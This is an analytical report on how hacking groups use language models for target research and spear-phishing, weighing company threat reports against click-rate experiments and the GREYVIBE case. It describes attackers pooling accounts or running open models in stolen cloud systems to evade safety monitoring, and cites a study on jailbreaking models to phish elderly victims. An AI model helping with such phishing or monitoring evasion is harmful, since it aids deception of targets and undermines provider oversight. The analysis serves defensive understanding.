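The closest match involved the group UNC6418. It used Gemini to look for sensitive account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards Google saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The recipients' accounts connected the model's user to the phishing emails, whereas in the UTA0388 case the sender's address did, and the order of events was clear. Google did not report whether Gemini had supplied the addresses or whether anyone fell for the emails. It discussed the case under government-backed activity but has not attributed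 UNC6418 to any country, so the best evidence of a model helping with target research may not concern a state-backed group.

The connection between Gemini use and later attacks is weaker for TEMP.Hex, a group based in China. The group used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on particular people, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google did not see the group attack those people as a result, but soon afterwards the group included similar targets in Pakistan in its campaign. That suggests the research informed the campaign, though the group may already have been planning to target Pakistan when it used Gemini.

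APT42's requests are a clearer example of what a model can contribute. The group searched for official email addresses and researched its targets' potential business partners to find a believable reason for making contact. It then gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario likely to get that person to respond. The most specific tailoring in the January 2025 report was to an organisation, but APT42 was now designing a false identity around one individual. Without a model, someone would have to read the biography, think about the person's interests and know the culture well enough to invent a plausible colleague.

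UNC2970, a North Korean group that overlaps with the Lazarus hackers (The Hacker News, 2026), poses as corporate recruiters to reach people in the defence industry. It used Gemini to profile valuable targets, gather information on major cybersecurity and defence companies, and map technical job roles and salaries. A fake recruiter needs these details because an engineer would notice an offer with the wrong title or an implausible salary.

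Google remarked that this activity blurs the line between ordinary professional research and reconnaissance. In January 2025, it had also seen a North Korean group ask about average salaries and jobs on LinkedIn, but had connected those questions to the scheme for placing North Koreans in remote IT jobs. Identifying an account's owner therefore doesn't show whether the user wants to offer a job or get one.

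In the same edition, Google made the broader claim that hackers use models to keep up the conversation in rapport-building phishing, and that this can improve their results. None of the cases it described shows hackers using a model to answer a target's reply. APT42's personas and UNC2970's profiles were preparation, and UNC1069's requests to reschedule meetings, from the previous edition, come closest to a conversation. The claim is plausible because a model that can write the first email can also write later ones, but Google gave no figures on whether more people responded.

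Google used stronger language for a general audience than in its full report. In a short post about the February edition, Google (2026) wrote that hackers were using AI to "create super-realistic phishing scams". In the full report, it said it had not yet observed government-backed groups achieving breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

### The move towards agents

In February, Google reported that hackers were interested in using agents, including to automate spear-phishing, but it had no evidence that anyone had used these capabilities in real attacks. Microsoft took a similar view in March. By May, Google described a shift towards agents that choose their own tools during an attack. Its main example was a suspected Chinese group that had used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents looked for exposed systems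 and checked them for flaws, but Google did not describe them sending messages to anyone.

Phishing takes up little of the May edition. Google reported that hackers had asked models about the hierarchies of departments such as finance, internal security and human resources at large companies, and about the companies' relationships with outside firms. These details would help them write better lures for employees with special access to systems or data. One hacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a prominent target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it. Google did not name the hackers in these examples or tie them to a state. It also noted that the most common uses were still research and troubleshooting, as they are for ordinary people.

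In May, Google also reported that UNC5673, a Chinese group that overlaps with TEMP.Hex, used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and passes requests through a shared point. Google warned that such tools can hide individual users from safety monitoring. A company that sees a few requests from each of many accounts will have more trouble recognising one group's campaign, so Google's series of reports may miss some activity.

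The September edition added that UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group, breaks into cloud systems and installs openly available models there, according to the Hebrew-language article *Google: Iran Has Moved to Using AI in Its Cyber Operations* (Kahan, 2026). The victim pays for the computing, and the group avoids the monitoring that comes with commercial models, so Google might not see the activity at all.

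In September, according to Kahan, APT42 was still using models to research public sources and write targeted phishing messages, and had also begun using them to develop attack infrastructure and try to reverse-engineer software licensing. As Google described it, the group's use of AI for phishing had changed little since January 2025, apart from the more personal tailoring reported in February.

*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a Chinese group was experimenting with a system to automate both breaking into networks and the work that follows. It asked several models to write attack scripts, produce spear-phishing lures and fix errors. UTA0388 had explored a similar idea when it researched automation with DeepSeek. Mitchell's account does not mention the system sending any of the lures, so it is evidence that a state-linked group tried to include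 phishing in an automated attack, but not that it succeeded.

In the case that attracted the most attention that month, a financially motivated attacker with no connection to a state used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). By then, Google's researchers considered it safe to assume that all threat actors were using AI "in some capacity" (Woollacott, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, 2026). If they are right, knowing that a particular group uses a model is of little use without knowing how.

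On 16 November 2026, Google reported what it believed was the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explained that Google's researchers did not attribute the attack to a state or a named group. They inferred that the hackers spoke Russian from comments in the code. That is weak evidence of government involvement, since many criminals also speak Russian. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, which are not obvious priorities for a spy agency.

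The system compared widely used software before and after each security update, worked out what flaw the update had fixed, and attacked machines whose owners had not yet installed it. Otto contrasted this with Google's earlier findings, in which people still directed the work and AI helped them write phishing lures or code. Google also described a Chinese group building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage, so states are interested in automating attacks too. Google had a commercial interest in the subject. On the same day, its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted a product that uses Gemini to counter autonomous attacks.

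The attack that Otto described did not require anyone to open an email or trust a stranger. The method suits hackers who will attack any vulnerable website they can find. APT42 usually wants access to particular officials and scholars, so it will often still have to deceive someone.

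## How much the models helped

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google wrote that language models made hackers faster without giving them new abilities. That claim covers two forms of what researchers call "uplift", which is how much better, faster or cheaper a model makes an attacker's work compared with other available tools. A model can let a group do something it could not do before, or do much more of what it already did. The companies mostly looked for unfamiliar techniques and found few. Phishing doesn't need unfamiliar techniques, so a group could increase its output several times over and still fit the companies' description.

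The claim of "no novel capabilities" can be true in general but false for a particular hacking group. People have always been able to write a polite letter in Japanese, but a group without a Japanese speaker may not have been able to before it used a language model.

### A worked example

For a group that wants its targets to write back, a simple measure of output is:

replies per working day = emails written per day × reply rate

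The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume that one person spends an eight-hour day on first emails and does nothing else.

| Way of working | Minutes per email | Emails per day | Reply rate | Replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and writing by hand | 30 | 16 | 5% | 0.8 |
| Model drafts, person checks quickly | 5 | 96 | 5% | 4.8 |
| Model drafts, person checks thoroughly | 15 | 32 | 5% | 1.6 |
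| Software sends drafts unchecked | 1 | 480 | 1% | 4.8 |

With a quick check, the operator gets six times the original number of replies from the same kind of email. With a thorough check, the operator gets only twice the original number. Without any check, the software gets as many replies as with a quick check, but it must email five times as many people. UTA0388's muddled emails suggest that at least one group accepted this kind of trade-off.

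The gain also depends on how many people a group wants to reach. Suppose it wants to email only 200 experts on North Korea. This takes about twelve and a half days by hand, or about two with a model and quick checks. The group gets ten replies either way, but only two if it uses the model without the checks. A group with a short list therefore gains more from a higher reply rate than from speed, unless it uses the time saved to widen the list or write more convincing follow-ups.

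### Experiments with volunteers and employees

In 2023, people still wrote better phishing emails than models did. SecurityWeek reported that IBM's security testers got clicks from 14% of recipients with a human-written email and 11% with an AI-written one. It also reported that Hoxhunt, a company that sells anti-phishing training, ran a series of tests and found AI 31% less effective than its human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt's percentages are relative, so they do not show how many people clicked.

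The best-known experiment is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and did not mention phishing. They randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25, so one person's click changed a group's click rate by about four percentage points.

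One group received an ordinary spam message, which the researchers had edited until email programs let it through. Another received an invitation, written by human experts, to apply for research projects. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote them an individual email. In one of these two groups, a person could correct the tool's work. The tool found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases.

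The AI emails did as well as the experts' invitation, and both did far better than the spam. Most of that advantage over the spam therefore comes from writing something relevant to the reader, whether a person or a model writes it. The experts sent the same email to their whole group, while the tool tailored each message, so the experiment doesn't show that the tool could match an expert who had researched each person.

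The clearest gain was in time. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per target to research and write an email by hand, though they timed this on only four targets. Checking a finished AI email took about a minute, and correcting one took 2 minutes and 41 seconds on average. These figures are approximate, because their economic calculations use somewhat different times. If click rates were equal, an operator who corrected every AI email would get roughly twelve times as many clicks per hour as one writing by hand, with no new technique. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, gives the same click rates, so it is not a second trial.

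The models look less impressive in a much larger experiment. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Their software searched the web for each email address, summarised what it found and wrote an email based on it. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 emails by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write. Other employees received generic emails.

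| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, human-written | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% |
| Tailored by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a model, with human corrections | 56% | No such group |
| Generic, human-written | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, model-written | No such group | 3.7% |

The handwritten emails drew clicks at more than twice the rate of the model's. Only 99 of them arrived, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the difference is statistically significant. The model was faster, taking about 45 seconds per email on one graphics card, while the researcher took seven minutes. In an hour, the researcher could write eight or nine emails, which would get about two clicks, and the model could write 80, which would get about eight. The model is therefore more useful to an attacker who needs a click from any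 employee, but a handwritten email is more likely to get one from a particular professor.

Czybik and colleagues wrote that tailoring by a model almost tripled the click rate, but their groups were not quite comparable. Only employees with some public information could receive a tailored email, and the generic emails went mostly to employees the web search found nothing about. In small comparison groups of people with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails. Among similar recipients, tailoring probably raised the click rate less than threefold.

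The employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a tailored email. Czybik and colleagues found that when the model had plenty of material, it tended to paraphrase and include fewer specific details in the email. These employees may also have been more careful in general. Either explanation matters for espionage, because officials and prominent scholars usually have long public records.

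An attacker could probably do better than 10%, because the university had warned its staff about the exercise and the researchers used small models that they could run on their own hardware. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any used in either experiment, so the results are weak evidence of the most that an attacker could now achieve.

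Two other studies provide more limited evidence. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people, or 11%, clicked. This shows that such emails can deceive people, but not how much AI helped, because there was no human-written email for comparison. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found model-written emails less suspicious than real phishing samples. Of the ten emails they found most suspicious, seven were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. The participants knew they had to judge the emails, which is different from opening one while busy.

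### The 54% figure in Microsoft's report

In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) wrote that 54% of recipients clicked when AI had automated the phishing emails, against 12% for ordinary phishing. These figures come from the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues with 101 volunteers, which is the only source cited in the paragraph and produced the same two percentages. Microsoft presented them in a section on how phishing had changed over the past year, so they can be mistaken for a finding from its monitoring of real attacks.

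The origin of the 54% figure became harder to see as it spread. In a summary of the report, Microsoft placed it next to its own count of 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* reported that AI emails were 4.5 times more likely to fool recipients, without mentioning an experiment.

Microsoft also repeated the estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Heiding and colleagues had calculated this for criminals. They assumed that each successful deception brought in $136 and that the share of clicks leading to money was the same as in ordinary marketing. A spy agency doesn't earn a fixed sum per victim, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not put a monetary value on attacks like the 2016 phishing of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

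### Why officials are different

The volunteers in the 2024 experiment had agreed to receive emails from strangers, and many were students who welcomed an offer of research work. An official who handles sensitive material has more reason to be suspicious and may have colleagues who examine odd messages. Click rates from experiments could therefore overstate how often espionage targets would click. But a state-backed group can use methods that a university ethics board would not allow, such as writing from a colleague's stolen mailbox. Czybik and colleagues contrasted their emails with attacks that intelligence services prepare over weeks.

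A click is also a poor measure of success for a group like Kimsuky, whose first emails usually aim only for a reply. None of these experiments tested a model that kept up a correspondence over days or weeks. A click also does not give an attacker access to a mailbox, since the target may still refuse to enter a password or open a file. Heiding and colleagues listed what happens after the click as a subject for later research.

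### GREYVIBE

Real attacks are weak evidence of how much AI helped, because nobody can rerun an attack without it. In May 2026, the Finnish security firm WithSecure (2026) revealed a group it calls GREYVIBE, which has attacked military, government and business targets in Ukraine since at least August 2025. The full account, Hassan Nejad's *GREYVIBE*, is unusually detailed because mistakes in the group's malware let WithSecure watch some of the operators' activity for months.

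GREYVIBE ran at least six spear-phishing campaigns impersonating Ukrainian organisations, including the state emergency service and an energy company. It also built websites for fake adult clubs to infect the phones and computers of Ukrainian soldiers. Its operators posed as women on Telegram, sometimes in local dating channels, and won the men's trust before sending them to the sites.

Hassan Nejad found strong signs that the group had used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram at most stages of its work. AI helped produce malware, commands for use after a break-in, and pictures and websites for the lures. The published summary does not list the text of the phishing emails or the Telegram conversations as AI-assisted. The GREYVIBE case is therefore good evidence that AI can help create the pictures and websites used in a deception, but weaker evidence that it helps write the messages.

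The case also tests the claim that models give hackers no new abilities. Hassan Nejad judged the group's sophistication low to moderate and thought AI probably helped it make up for missing skills and work faster. WithSecure put this more strongly in its *GREYVIBE* announcement for its online community, writing that actors who "previously lacked the skills for this kind of operation can now run it". If that is right, AI gave GREYVIBE an ability that was new to the group, though other hackers had long had it.

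WithSecure's evidence does not show whether the group could have built its custom malware without a model's help. The company did not observe the group working without AI, and it suspects that some members are current or former cybercriminals, who may already have had considerable experience.

GREYVIBE may not be a state-backed group either. WithSecure has high confidence that the group's activity serves Russian interests, and the operators speak Russian and work Moscow hours. But they also installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines, which is odd for an intelligence service. Hassan Nejad left open whether the operators had joined a state group, took orders from the state while remaining independent, or worked in a mixed team. SecurityWeek's *Russia-Linked ‘GreyVibe’ Attackers Use AI to Supercharge Cyberattacks* also noted this uncertainty.

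### Phishing volumes

Microsoft counted fewer phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, though one might expect the total to rise if models multiplied everyone's output. Cybersecurity Dive gives Microsoft's count for January to March as 8.3 billion. Microsoft reported about 7.6 billion for April to June, with the monthly number falling from 2.7 billion to 2.4 billion.

The totals mostly reflect crime, so they are not evidence that AI made little difference to spies. A few criminal services can also change parts of the totals sharply. In March 2026, Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools, and by June the number of emails linked to it had fallen 92% from its earlier average. Attempts to trick businesses by impersonating executives or colleagues more than doubled in April and then fell back. Microsoft attributed the jump to a few very large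 campaigns.

Targeted espionage would not show up in totals this large. If a state-backed group increased its output from 1,000 tailored emails a quarter to 10,000, those emails would still be only about one in 760,000 of the second-quarter total. Microsoft also found in 2025 that espionage was the sole motive in only 4% of the break-ins it helped customers respond to.

A large volume of personalised email does not prove that anyone used a language model. On 1 June 2026, one criminal campaign reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. Microsoft described how ordinary software filled in executives' names and recorded who had opened the messages, and it did not attribute the text to AI. A fair estimate of how much a model adds would compare it with this kind of automation as well as with a person typing each email.

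### The limits of the companies' evidence

The AI companies can count only the accounts they detect. They acknowledge in their reports that a group may use several models, including some on its own machines. The experiment by Czybik and colleagues shows that running models locally is practical for phishing. Their system used local models to profile thousands of people and write the emails, at about three cents each, so no AI company would have seen the requests.

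Even complete records of a group's requests to a model would not show how well its phishing emails worked. Measuring how much the model helped would require knowing how many emails the group sent, how many replies and passwords it obtained, and how many hours its staff worked, both before and after it began using the model. No company has published such a comparison for any of the groups in its reports.

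The companies are also reporting on their own products. AI companies benefit if readers believe their models add little to an attacker's abilities, while security companies benefit if readers believe the threat is growing. Microsoft and Google sell both AI and security products, so it isn't obvious which way their interests would bias their reports. WithSecure and Hoxhunt also sell security products, so their claims about AI deserve the same caution.

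Heiding and Lermen criticise companies' efforts to find and stop misuse, including OpenAI's, as voluntary, inconsistent between companies and lacking any means of enforcement. They want governments to consider making this monitoring a legal duty, possibly with liability for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. A legal duty could make reporting more consistent, but it would not reveal what hackers do with models they run on their own computers.

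These criticisms have fair replies. A request in an account's records is direct evidence that someone used a model, while outsiders usually have to guess from strange wording or leftover emojis. The companies also published cases that reflect badly on them, in which their models wrote phishing emails for foreign spies. Google, using its own records, reached much the same view as Microsoft and OpenAI, which makes it less likely that one company misread its data. However, all three were looking at requests and had similar blind spots.

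Later reports were also less reassuring, which is hard to explain if the companies only wanted to play down the danger. In the summary of its next *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI was lowering the cost of sophisticated capabilities and letting attackers work faster, at larger scale and with more autonomy. Most of this concerns hacking in general, but Microsoft also wrote that phishing and impersonation techniques "remain effective even as AI changes their speed, scale, and personalization". This is still compatible with the early finding that the models had not given attackers new methods, because it describes familiar methods that they can use more often and tailor more closely to each target.
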